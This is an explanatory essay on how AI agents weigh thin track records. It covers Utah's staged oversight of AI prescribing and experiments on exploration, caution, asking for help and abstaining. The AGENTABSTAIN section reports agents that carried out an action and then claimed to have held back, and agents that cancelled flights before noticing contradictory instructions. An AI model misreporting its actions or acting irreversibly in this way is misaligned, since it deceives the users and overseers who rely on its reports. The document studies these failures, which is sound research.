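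Shen et al. could not tell from a mouse's behaviour whether it was timid because it expected more danger or because it gave more weight to bad outcomes. These explanations would call for different remedies in an artificial agent. More safe runs would correct an overly pessimistic belief about an action, but an agent that gives extra weight to disasters would remain more cautious even if it knew the action's exact failure rate.

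### Utah's schedule for acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the app examines photographs of the patient's face and asks about medical history. It handles only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

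Utah's pilot of an AI system that issues initial prescriptions reduces physician oversight in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the system's decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

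The formulas above show what we could conclude from such numbers if the physicians found no errors. This is an illustration, not the state's reasoning.

| Patients without an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Largest k this supports |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 33 |
| 500 | 0.60% | about 166 |

By this calculation, 500 clean cases would be enough if a typical error were 100 times as bad as a correct prescription is good, but not if it were 1,000 times as bad. The limits apply only to patients like those already treated. If 2% of patients have a condition that changes which treatment is safe, the first 500 would include about ten of them, and ten clean cases leave an upper limit of 26% on the error rate for that group. A clean review also shows only that a physician agreed with the prescription, and some side effects may take weeks to appear.

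The order of the stages makes sense because the system first builds up a record while a physician can catch its mistakes before they reach the patient. In the second stage, a bad prescription may reach the patient before anyone reviews it. The weekly samples can then show whether performance has changed, but they detect common problems much better than rare ones. If physicians checked 20 cases a week, their chance of seeing at least one error in the first week would be 64% at a 5% error rate, but only 18% at a 1% error rate.

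Utah's earlier pilot, which uses a system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions, has a longer schedule. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review renewals in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. If all 1,250 were clean, the upper limit would be 0.24%. But the pilot covers 192 drugs, and if the counts apply to all of them together, each drug gets an average of six or seven patients. Six clean cases leave an upper limit of 39%, as they did for B. The full record is therefore reassuring about a particular drug only if the system makes much the same kinds of error with all of them.

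### When caution should return

An agent that only relaxes its caution over time is assuming that nothing important changes. Suppose B has 300 clean live runs when its developer releases a new version. With a uniform prior, the old version's average failure rate was 1/302, so the agent would have run it for any k up to about 300. If there is a 10% chance that the update changed B so much that the old record no longer applies, the average failure rate rises to 0.9 × 1/302 + 0.1 × 1/2, or about 5.3%, and the agent should run B only if k is below about 18.

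This renewed caution can fall quickly. After ten clean runs of the new version, the chance that the old record is worthless drops from 10% to about 1%, and the limit on k rises back to nearly 250. But ten runs mainly rule out a version that fails often. A version with a new fault that appears once in 300 runs would pass all ten 97% of the time, so the agent needs a longer trial if k is large.

Some of the mice behaved similarly. In a separate condition, nine mice met a familiar object in a new setting. The model's fits suggest that six of them were afraid enough at first to approach cautiously, but became confident sooner than the brave mice that had never seen the object. Shen et al. note that the mice may simply have forgotten some of what they had learned.

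The agent should treat new conditions like a new version. If the company starts to receive much larger batches, the agent should count only its clean runs at that size, and there may be none. It can handle ordinary batches with as little caution as before.

An update to the agent's language model is easier to miss, because the tools and the log stay the same. The log then mixes the old model's decisions with the new one's, and the new model may use B on files the old one would have left alone. Operators can record the model's version with every run and require someone to approve each update. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) similarly requires all parties to sign any amendment to the pilot's proposal, including its safety protocol. This kind of approval is a natural time to decide how many of the earlier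 cases still count.

Starting again from zero after every update would often be impractical. A company that updates its model monthly gets about thirty nightly runs from each version, which is barely enough for a k of 10. It can keep using part of the old record by giving the new model the situations in the log and comparing its choices with the old ones. Where the choices match, the recorded outcome is still evidence of what would happen. If they differ in 30 cases out of 1,000, the company needs new trials for those 30.

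## Experiments in which agents choose from a record

A designer can build any of these rules into an agent. But many agents are language models with a list of tools and no instructions on how to weigh six runs against 400. To find out how these agents choose, researchers have tested them with urns, slot machines, simulated laboratories and pairs of tools much like A and B. The researchers usually set the true odds themselves, so they know which choices were mistakes.

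### Known and unknown urns

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Ellsberg's urns, a choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown mix of winning and losing outcomes. The main results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It chose the known gamble almost every time, which Tak and colleagues list among its departures from human behaviour.

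Risk aversion doesn't explain this. When the same model chose between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds, it nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff.

However, a choice between two evenly matched gambles shows which one an agent prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose an agent follows the Hurwicz rule, and the share of winning balls in the unknown urn could be anything from none to all. The unknown urn is then worth 1 − α, compared with 0.5 for the known one. An agent with α = 0.51 picks the known urn every time, and so does a maxmin agent. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to raise the prize on the unknown urn. The first agent would switch once the prize was about 2% larger, but the maxmin agent never would. Qwen3-4B's training text also presumably included accounts of Ellsberg's paradox, so its answers may partly reflect them.

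A more detailed measurement in people comes from *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of an experiment in which 154 participants repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in only one of three possible states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. Participants could avoid all ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two uncertain assets. Prices varied between choices, so the purchases show how much return people gave up to avoid ambiguity.

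On average they gave up little. The best-fitting Hurwicz weight was typically just above one half, which means mild ambiguity aversion. A model with ambiguity aversion was the better fit for 42.9% of the participants, and a model with a single fixed probability was the better fit for 44.8%. The two models fit the rest equally well.

The tasks are too different to show how much more averse the language model is. But people clearly vary widely, and copies of one model may not. If a thousand human operators each had to choose between A and B, many would probably try B, while a thousand copies of an agent that always picks known odds would all stay with A.

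Designers can also train an agent to avoid or seek ambiguity. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained a group of agents on a set of situations, so that their estimates agreed in those situations but differed in unfamiliar ones. Another agent then learned to act on the group's estimates. It became averse to ambiguity if disagreement had come with low payoffs during its training, and sought ambiguity if disagreement had come with high payoffs. An agent may therefore be wary of B because unfamiliar situations went badly in its training, which may not resemble the company's database.

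### Rare events and the description–experience gap

An agent can learn the odds from a description, such as "fails one time in ten", or from watching the outcomes. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, studied learning from outcomes. They had 110 people and two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options 100 times. None of them knew the payoffs in advance, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid. Each person or model instance faced one of four tasks.

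| Task | Option X pays | Option Y pays | Better on average | People choosing Y | Models choosing Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss | 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | X | 71% | 74–90% |
| Rare gain | 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | Y | 28% | 14–49% |
| Payoffs rise together | 6 or 0 | 8 or 0, on the same trials as X | Y | 91% | 59–96% |
| Payoffs alternate | 6 or 0 | 9 or 0, when X pays the opposite | Y | 65% | 50–61% |

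In the tasks with rare events, people chose as if those events were rarer than they were. Psychologists call this *underweighting of rare events*. When people read the odds instead, they tend to give rare events too much weight. This difference is called the *description–experience gap*.

Relying on a few remembered trials would produce such underweighting. Someone who judges the rare-loss gamble by five past trials has a 59% chance of recalling no loss, and the gamble then seems to offer a gain without risk. The hot stove effect can't explain the underweighting here, because participants saw the payoffs of the option they had not chosen.

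The models made the same error for a different reason. On average, 78% to 91% of their choices matched those of a player who picks whichever option paid more on the last trial, compared with 67% for people. After a loss of 10, nearly all the models avoided the gamble on the next trial, but the effect had almost disappeared one trial later. This happened even when every prompt contained the full history.

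A rare event influenced people least three trials after it occurred, and its influence then grew again. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people looking for patterns in the sequence.

If B destroyed one batch in ten, an agent that behaved like these models would avoid B the next night and then go back to it. But GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash are small models from 2024, and newer models may use a history better.

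Language models may also have a description–experience gap. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B weighted stated probabilities almost exactly as it should, whereas the models in the other study, which saw only outcomes, mostly followed the latest one. The two studies used different models, so the format may not explain the difference. Still, it is easy to give the night agent a line such as "60 failures in 400 runs" as well as the raw log.

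### Settling too early

Horowitz and Plonsky showed their participants the payoffs of both options, so nobody had to explore. Usually an agent sees only the result of the option it chose. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent passed arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each of 50 rounds, the agent saw how often it had used each peer and how well that peer had done.

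Choi and colleagues ran this experiment 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The agents usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and kept it for the rest of the run. In many runs it was the worse peer. UCB, their baseline, kept sampling both and mostly ended up with the better one.

The better peer is hard to identify. An agent that tries each peer three times and then commits to the one with the better record, choosing at random if they tie, will pick the worse peer about 41% of the time. Even after 25 trials of each, it would still do so about 24% of the time. Ending up with the worse peer is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement, and it means at most five fewer correct answers in 50. The agents' clearer fault was to stop checking when they had so little evidence.

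In a longer experiment, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026, *DORA Explorer*) ran Llama-3.1 8B, a small older model, on a bandit problem with 500 rounds. They varied the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. In 85% to 90% of runs at temperatures from 0 to 1, the model never chose the best option in the second half of the rounds.

| Method | Regret after 500 rounds |
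|---|---|
| UCB | 18 |
| Thompson sampling | 26 |
| Always the highest average so far | 49 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 0 to 1 | 87–90 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1 8B with DORA | 29 |

With DORA, the model proposes several different actions and a separate procedure picks among them, almost at random at first and more selectively later. Gurjar and colleagues argue that this works better than using a high temperature, because randomly varying the wording often just rephrases the same action or produces an invalid one. They ran the model only 20 times per setting, but the difference between 90 and 29 is far too large to be due to chance.

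### Names that outweigh results

A tool's name can act as a prior, and *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how strong that prior is. In the simplest version, three actions always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once would identify the best. Only the names changed. They were random strings, or ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest" that were either correct or swapped.

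The next table gives the regret in a clothing recommendation task, on a scale from 0 (always the best action) to 1 (always the worst). UCB had a regret of 0.15.

| Model | Random names | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

With swapped ranks, OLMo chose the worst action in every round. Gemini largely ignored the ranks, but names that drew on knowledge of clothes and the weather misled it, and its regret rose to 0.56. With correct names, Qwen and OLMo did better than UCB because they skipped exploration. A good name is useful evidence about an untried tool, but it is a mistake to keep relying on the name when the tool is very easy to test.

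The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75), even though the gaps between them were the same. A model that receives 25 points has nothing to compare them with, and may treat any positive number as a success.

Austin and colleagues also tried warning the models that names might mislead. The warning alone increased exploration slightly, and adding "Make sure to explore" increased it a lot. Both prompts usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, but the effect's size varied widely between models and tasks. With only ten runs per condition, the smaller differences are unreliable, but the largest are not in doubt. Given those large differences, a company that plans to rely on an agent's choice between tools called "safe_transfer" and "legacy_copy" can first swap the names and see whether the choice follows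 the name or the record.

### Planning to explore

The agents in these bandit problems might not have been trying to explore. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined intentions directly. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven sets of real measurements of proteins, catalysts and chemical reactions. The models proposed three to ten experiments in each of ten rounds, and a lookup table supplied the results.

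The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning. A separate language model rated how strongly each passage expressed an intention to explore. Akke and colleagues compared these ratings with how far the chosen experiments were from earlier ones, how unusual they were, and how much new ground they covered. The ratings' correlation with distance and rarity was indistinguishable from zero, and their correlation with new ground was only weakly positive.

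The models chose experiments very similar to those already listed in the prompt. Akke and colleagues think the models were unable to pick out the candidates they knew least about, rather than pretending to explore. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the measures. Giving them a statistical tool that reported how uncertain each prediction was moved their choices about halfway towards those of standard search methods. Their choices changed most when the list of past results was also removed, so that they could use the data only through the tool. They then favoured uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling does.

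It isn't clear that this found better molecules. Removing the list had mixed effects on performance, and seven datasets were too few to settle the question. Staying close to earlier successes can work well where the best candidates resemble one another.

Akke and colleagues also tested how far the models' beliefs moved after new results. A rational agent that expects its estimate to rise later should raise it now, so it should not be able to predict the direction of its next change. But the models' high estimates tended to fall later and their low ones to rise, which means the models had overreacted to earlier results. The researchers inferred these beliefs from the models' written reasoning, but beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose showed the same pattern.

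### Re-testing too much or too little

When measurements are noisy, an agent has to decide whether to check a promising option again or try a new one. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) studies this choice in a simulated laboratory. Each candidate is a string of four letters, which gives 160,000 candidates, and only 7% work at all. The agent can make 60 measurements, four at a time, and then picks one final candidate. Each reading has a random error of about 7.3% of the true value, and about 15% of measurements fail.

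Errors of this size matter when good candidates are close in value. If two candidates have true values of 8.0 and 7.6, the worse one will look better about 31% of the time after one reading of each, and about 16% of the time after four readings of each.

Karim and Keon divide an agent's shortfall into two parts:

- *exploration loss* = value of the best candidate that exists − value of the best candidate the agent measured;
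- *selection loss* = value of the best candidate the agent measured − value of its final pick.

An agent that keeps re-testing a few candidates risks a large exploration loss, while one that trusts single readings risks a large selection loss because of the optimizer's curse.

They tested five models on an artificial set of values called the grid and on real data for two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, with the names scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. For comparison, they wrote a simple "guessing rule" that re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses the other measurements to test small variations of it. The best possible pick is worth 8.76 in each case.

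| Agent | Re-tests, grid | Final pick, grid | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the grid, every model did worse than the guessing rule, but for different reasons. The three models that re-tested most explored worse than the rule, with exploration losses of 0.94 to 1.04 compared with its 0.67, but they picked almost perfectly among the few candidates they had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the rule but chose worse, with a selection loss of 0.38 compared with the rule's 0.23. It based its final pick on a single reading in 78% of its grid runs, even though it sometimes wrote more than 16,000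 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before placing one round of orders.

Karim and Keon gave the guessing rule one advantage by setting its number of re-tests afterwards to whatever worked best on each set of values. But a second rule, which learns only from its own readings, also beat every model on the grid.

Heavy re-testing looks like caution about noise, but Karim and Keon found evidence against that explanation. When they made every reading exact, the same three models still spent half to nearly all of their measurements on re-tests. They then gave these models three aids, one at a time:

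- a running summary of each candidate's readings, in case the models were losing track;
- a note on how a candidate's value depends on its letters, in case they didn't know where to look;
- a menu of ten untried candidates similar to the best ones so far, in case they had run out of ideas.

The summary and the note changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, but the menu cut it sharply in all three models. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had used their 60 measurements on an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates. With the menu, their final picks improved by more than three units. These models had apparently been re-testing because most of the new candidates they thought of didn't work, and a re-test was always available.

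The menu had no measurable effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had plenty of candidates. Karim and Keon instead replayed its grid runs and used the last round to re-test its leading candidates, which recovered at most about 23% of its selection loss. By then the model had dozens of candidates with one reading each, and four more readings could check only a few of them. An agent that relies on single readings therefore probably needs to re-test throughout, not just before it decides.

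The right amount of re-testing also depends on the problem. The ten best candidates on the grid are too close in value for one reading to rank them, but on GB1 they are far enough apart that the guessing rule works best with almost no re-testing.

### Lessons written after bad luck

Many agents write notes about their past runs and read them before the next one. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such notes turn chance results into advice. The experiment closely resembles the choice between A and B. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools and a log of 180 to 365 runs of each. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In one sample prompt, the task was to export the night's sales records, and the tools had succeeded 202 and 145 times in 240 runs each.

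In the main condition, the previous run had used the better tool, which failed because of a temporary error. A language model read an account of that run and wrote a lesson from it. In a new session, the same model saw the full log, the previous result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next. In the sample prompt, one more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it was still a much better choice.

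Across eleven models, the reader named the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given the lesson. The rate fell to 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, and also when the lesson had been written after a success. All these readers knew about the failure and had the same log, so the lesson made the difference. It had this effect only when combined with knowledge of the failure. When the previous run had succeeded, the same lesson led to the worse tool in 0.2% of cases.

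Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. With those logs, the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by about 4 percentage points, after subtracting its small effect following a success. Without that statement, the increase was about 18 points. Some of those choices might be defensible, because a failure can be the first sign of a lasting fault. But the fault would have to be fairly likely. In the sample prompt, switching makes sense only if the agent already thought there was at least a 6% chance that the better tool had broken down completely. The lesson also contained no new evidence about a fault.

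The models differed widely. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 always chose the better tool in these conditions, while GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed effects of only 3 to 5 points. The other six were more susceptible. The table shows how often they named the worse tool after the chance failure, both with the original instructions for writing lessons and with two changes to them.

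| Model | Ordinary lesson | Irrelevant note | One instruction for all outcomes | "Judge the decision" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
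| All eleven models | 11.6% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

The ordinary instructions came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that uses one prompt after successes and another after failures. Under the failure prompt, the writer has to explain why the run failed and how to prevent that in future, which implies that someone made a mistake. One remedy added three sentences telling the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. The other used a single prompt for both outcomes and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change. Both remedies helped on average, but neither helped Mistral Large 4.

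Nakayashiki tried these remedies only on failures caused by bad luck. A prompt that encourages an agent to change nothing could also make it ignore a broken tool. The company would have to test the prompt in both cases before adopting it.

Some of the lessons that misled their readers gave reasonable advice. They recommended switching to the other tool if an error occurred during a run, but the reader applied this to its first choice on the next run. Stating exactly when a lesson applies could prevent this. Nakayashiki didn't test a note that reported the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect may come from repeating that the failure happened.

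Good luck did much less harm. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, readers given the resulting lesson named that tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for readers given an irrelevant note. A model's response to obvious manipulation was also a poor guide to whether misleading lessons would affect it. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost entirely ignored a planted note telling them to use the worse tool every time, yet both followed misleading lessons they had written themselves.

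A single lesson of this kind does little harm in version one. With the success rates in the sample prompt, an increase of 11.2 points adds about one failed run for every 38 chance failures of the better tool. But the experiment tested only one lesson, read once. An agent that switches to the worse tool will see more failures and write more lessons, and the study doesn't show whether those lessons would correct the mistake or add to it.

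### Too timid and too trusting

Some of these results seem to conflict. Language models seemed overly cautious when they avoided an unknown urn, settled on one peer and re-tested the same candidates. But they also seemed to trust names, single readings and their own lessons too readily. Akke and colleagues found both faults in the same five models, which changed their beliefs too much after each result but kept their next experiments close to earlier ones.

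The models may rely too heavily on whatever is already in the prompt, which would explain much of this evidence. They would then give too much weight to the latest result or a written lesson, and too little thought to options the prompt has no information about. This can't be the full explanation, because Karim and Keon's summary of past readings gave the models more evidence and hardly changed what they did.

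If this is roughly right, telling an agent to be more careful could have unpredictable effects. One model might run A for the 401st time, while another might drop A after a single bad night. Instructions to explore had no effect on Akke and colleagues' measures, and in a larger experiment by Choi and colleagues they often led to worse results than choosing peers at random. One change of wording passed Karim and Keon's planned test but had almost no effect when they repeated the test with new random numbers. Changes to the task, such as adding a menu of candidates or a separate program that chooses which option to try, produced some of the largest improvements, although they too worked only for agents with the fault they addressed.

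Newer models avoid some of these errors but not all. GPT-6.1 Sol made no mistakes with Nakayashiki's two logs, which came with the successes already counted. In Karim and Keon's laboratory, where it had to decide which evidence to collect, it still made a worse final pick on the grid than a short script. The most extreme failures to explore came from small or older models, so their exact rates are weak evidence of how a current agent would behave.

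The settings are also artificial, since the agents played for points or only named a tool, and no mistake destroyed anything. Nearly all the records were representative, though the swapped names came close to an exception. These experiments are therefore relevant mainly to a thin record in version one.

The company could test the harder case itself by showing its agent the records of two tools, 400 live runs for A and 600 clean runs on small test files for B, and asking which to use on a live batch. It would mention the small file size in half of the prompts. In half of the prompts with that detail and half of those without it, it would add that a failure destroys the batch. If the agent picks B equally often in all four versions, it is ignoring both the size of B's test files and the consequences of a failure.

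## Experiments in which agents may stop or ask for help

In most of the experiments above, the agent had to pick one of the options it was given. But in version two, the night agent may do best to leave the records alone or wake the administrator. Researchers have tested whether agents stop or ask for help at the right moments. The first tests used agents trained on games and pictures, and more recent ones used language models that can cancel bookings and transfer money in simulated systems.

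### A coin in a new place

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past gaps and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that when researchers put the coin somewhere else, a trained agent often ignores it and runs skilfully to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand wall had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent had no way to learn which was the goal. This kind of error is called *goal misgeneralization*.

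In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave such an agent a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with the coin moved. They tried two signals for when to ask for help: the agent's own uncertainty about its next move, and an anomaly detector that compared each screen, or the agent's internal description of it, with those from training.

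Asking for help based on any of the signals worked better than never asking. But an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, did better than agents that used signals based on doubt and about as well as the one that used the anomaly detector. The agent that asked when in doubt rarely did so when it came to the coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin and the level had not ended.

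To find out why, the researchers trained two programs on the changed levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. One used the screen image, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used only the agent's internal description. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and its requests came mostly near ledges. The internal description apparently contained nothing about the coin, so a program that relied on it could not detect that the coin had moved.

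In a follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The benchmark was an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when its preferred move had a low probability, and under the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors, including the anomaly detector from the first study and one based on several networks, did not beat the benchmark.

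The fixed-probability rule works because the longer an attempt lasts, the more likely the agent is to ask for help. If the agent asks with probability 0.5% at each step, it has a 39% chance of asking within 100 steps and a 92% chance within 500. An agent that runs into the coin by luck finishes early and seldom asks, while one stuck at the wall almost certainly will. Plaut points out that the rule succeeds only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the character, help would come too late. In version two, B could destroy the batch on its first run, long before an agent following this rule was likely to ask.

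### Learning which option is safe

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Each agent had eleven actions. Ten named a digit and gave a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh stood for asking for help and always gave a reward of 0.25, but the agent had to discover this. The researchers then showed the agents pictures of clothes and letters. An ordinary agent, which predicts each action's reward with one neural network and picks the action with the highest prediction, chose the eleventh action for fewer than 2% of the clothes pictures.

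Their own method trains many networks on the same digits from different random starting points. The networks make similar predictions for digits and for the steady 0.25, but different predictions of the reward for naming a digit when the picture shows a boot. The agent repeatedly draws N networks, picks the k that predict the lowest rewards, and improves its policy based on the average of those k predictions. Using only the lowest of 20 predictions makes the agent very pessimistic, while using all N makes it neutral.

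The most pessimistic agent asked for help with 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters when it worked out a separate policy for each picture. When a single policy had to serve all the pictures, it asked about 29% of the clothes and at most 6% of the letters. It asked about fewer than 2% of the familiar digits. The letters it failed to ask about, such as "o" and "s", looked like digits.

A second task had no help action. Naming the digit *a* earned a + 1 if it was right and lost (a + 2)/9 if it was wrong. A blind guess loses 0.1 on average whichever digit the agent names, but a wrong "0" loses 0.22 and a wrong "9" loses 1.22. On the clothes, pessimistic agents named low digits more often, although nobody had labelled these as cautious. In a driving game, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training. When they later appeared on the road, neutral agents still drove at nearly full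 speed, while pessimistic agents slowed down and hit fewer of them.

This kind of caution depended on experience. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, agents trained on only 600 digits did not ask more often when the researchers made them more pessimistic, because the networks hadn't yet learned that the eleventh action gave a reliable reward. With 6,000 digits, more pessimistic agents did ask more often, and the link was even stronger than with all 60,000. An agent usually becomes less cautious about an action as that action's record grows, but here a longer record of ordinary cases made the agent more careful with strange ones, since it first had to learn which option was safe.

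Disagreement between networks was useful here but not in CoinRun, probably because a boot looks nothing like a digit, while moving a coin changes only a small part of the screen. B's live files may be more like the moved coin if they differ from the test files only in size. The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change its surroundings, which a language-model agent rarely does.

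### What each question buys

*ENCP* (2026) measures how much help an agent needs when it follows written directions through simulated buildings. At each step, the method computes a set of moves that should include the right one at a chosen rate. The agent asks for help when the set exceeds a size limit, so lowering the limit makes it ask more often.

| Ask rate | Successful journeys | Gain per extra percentage point of asking |
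|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% | – |
| 6.4% | 76.9% | 0.89 points |
| 32.3% | 91.1% | 0.55 points |
| 68.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 points |

The first questions are the most valuable because they concern the steps where the agent has most doubt. Gaining the last 7.7 points of success requires more than doubling the number of questions, which may be worthwhile if a failure destroys something but not if the agent can try again. The mentor was a program that knew the whole map and never made a mistake, so these figures overstate the help an imperfect mentor would give.

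### Permission to quit

A language model can follow written instructions about when to stop without extra training. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, running every task under three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit in certain situations, including when it couldn't rule out harm from any of its possible next actions or lacked the information to act safely. Another language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

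| Prompt | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Almost any agent that followed the third prompt literally would stop, because it can rarely rule out all harm. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the models followed it more loosely. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models gained 0.64 in safety on average, more than the open models, but some of them also lost more helpfulness.

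Some of this gain may come from the reminder about safety, and no prompt gave that reminder on its own. This may not matter much to a company that only wants a safer agent, but it does matter to a designer deciding whether to build a proper way of quitting into the agent's tools.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests stopping and acting together, because an agent that always quits would otherwise look very safe. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or two documents that contradict each other, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores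 at most 25%.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

These models date from May 2026 or earlier. Being good at tasks did not make a model good at stopping, and a model that completed one task of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other. The models usually noticed when they lacked a suitable tool, but did worst when their sources conflicted. When the problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after it had already appeared in a tool's output.

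In the most worrying failure, the agent carried out the action and then claimed to have held back. This happened in only 2.6% of the tasks that called for abstention, but GPT-5.1 did it about 10% of the time on tasks that changed something. In a related failure, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A user who reads only the final message may believe that nothing happened, so operators should check the log of actions as well as the agent's report.

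### What the tools let an agent see

Agents sometimes fail to stop because of the information they receive. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations fitted the name. They varied only what the search tool returned. The next table shows how often the agents went ahead without asking. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

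| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents often knew about the second reservation and cancelled the first anyway. The newest models always opened the second record when the tool gave a count, and then never cancelled. More reasoning may explain part of the improvement. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120b, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%.

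No amount of reasoning helps in the second row. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether one record exists or two, the agent must act equally often in both cases until it asks somebody. This result closely resembles the limits on detecting unfamiliar cases. Similarly, if the night agent's log listed B's six successes but left out the file sizes, even the most careful model could not tell from it that B's record was unrepresentative.

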